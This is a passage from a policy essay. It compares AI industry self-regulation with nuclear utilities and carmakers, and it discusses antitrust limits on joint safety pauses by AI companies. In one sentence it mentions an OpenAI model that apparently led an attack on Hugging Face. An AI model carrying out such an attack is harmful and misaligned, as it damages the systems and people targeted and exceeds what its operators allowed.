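AI has two advantages that the chemical industry lacked. First, only a few companies build the most capable models, and free riding is a smaller problem when each company's conduct visibly affects the whole industry's prospects. Second, those companies share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares them with nuclear utilities, because many experts expect AI accidents, like Three Mile Island, to be rare, catastrophic and heavily covered by the media.

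The utilities had an easier task than AI companies do, however. Most American utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so a plant that shut down for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. Much of INPO's advice also made plants generate more electricity. An AI company that delays a model for several weeks may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and some safeguards earn it nothing.

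It is also harder to agree on what an AI test shows than on whether a reactor has shut down or a factory gate has a lock. In 2026 the evaluator METR thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, while the company thought they had not. OpenAI has not said whether the model that led the attack on Hugging Face reached the company's Critical level. The parties to a joint agreement would have to settle such questions before anyone could impose a penalty, and each company would have a reason to argue for the answer that let it continue.

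The cases also differ in how much harm a single defector can do. When European carmakers made 71% of the cut they had promised, the public got about 71% of the benefit. If five of six AI companies stop their models from helping someone build a biological weapon and the sixth does not, the public may get very little protection. The RSPB's researchers advise against voluntary schemes where success depends on nearly everyone taking part and complying, or where the risks are irreversible or poorly understood. Some of the dangers AI companies warn about meet all of these conditions.

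Foreign developers make the problem worse. A careless reactor operator abroad could damage nuclear power's reputation, but it could not sell its electricity to customers in Ohio. A foreign AI company can sell its model to American customers without joining the White House Accord, and American campaigners and prosecutors have less power over it. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, joined the Seoul commitments but missed the deadline for publishing its framework.

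Self-regulation in nuclear power also depended on a regulator that could close a plant. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. New laws in California and the European Union have changed this somewhat, but the authorities there have nothing like the American nuclear regulator's record of shutting down plants.

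### Competition law and joint limits

Companies could make delay less costly by all delaying together, but that could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to slow development could count as an agreement to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that existing exemptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei asked in his September essay for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits.

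*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines a plan by Alaga and Schuett in which companies would pause work on a model that failed tests for dangerous abilities. In the mildest version, the companies make no commitment and pause only under public pressure, which raises little legal concern. In a stronger version, they sign a contract to have a third party run the tests, notify one another of failures and pause certain work. A contract is much closer to what the Sherman Act covers, so making a joint pause enforceable also increases the legal risk.

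A European case shows why competition authorities are wary. Carmakers that had worked together on exhaust-cleaning technology agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French news report. The carmakers had limited something the public wanted more of. An agreement on minimum safety tests would be much easier to defend. A limit on how capable AI models may become resembles both, because it sets a maximum but is meant to improve safety.

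Clubic also quotes lawyers who think the companies could reduce the risk. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, says they should have emphasised common safety procedures, with slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophes promote competition and that existing legal doctrine protects such agreements.

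Others doubt that the companies need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security.

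Kanter's point holds for much of what the companies want to do, such as sharing information about attacks or agreeing how to test models, but it is less reassuring about a joint slowdown. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any company with concerns, and pointed to a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity as a possible template. That statement covers the exchange of technical information about threats, but does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop their models or when to release them.
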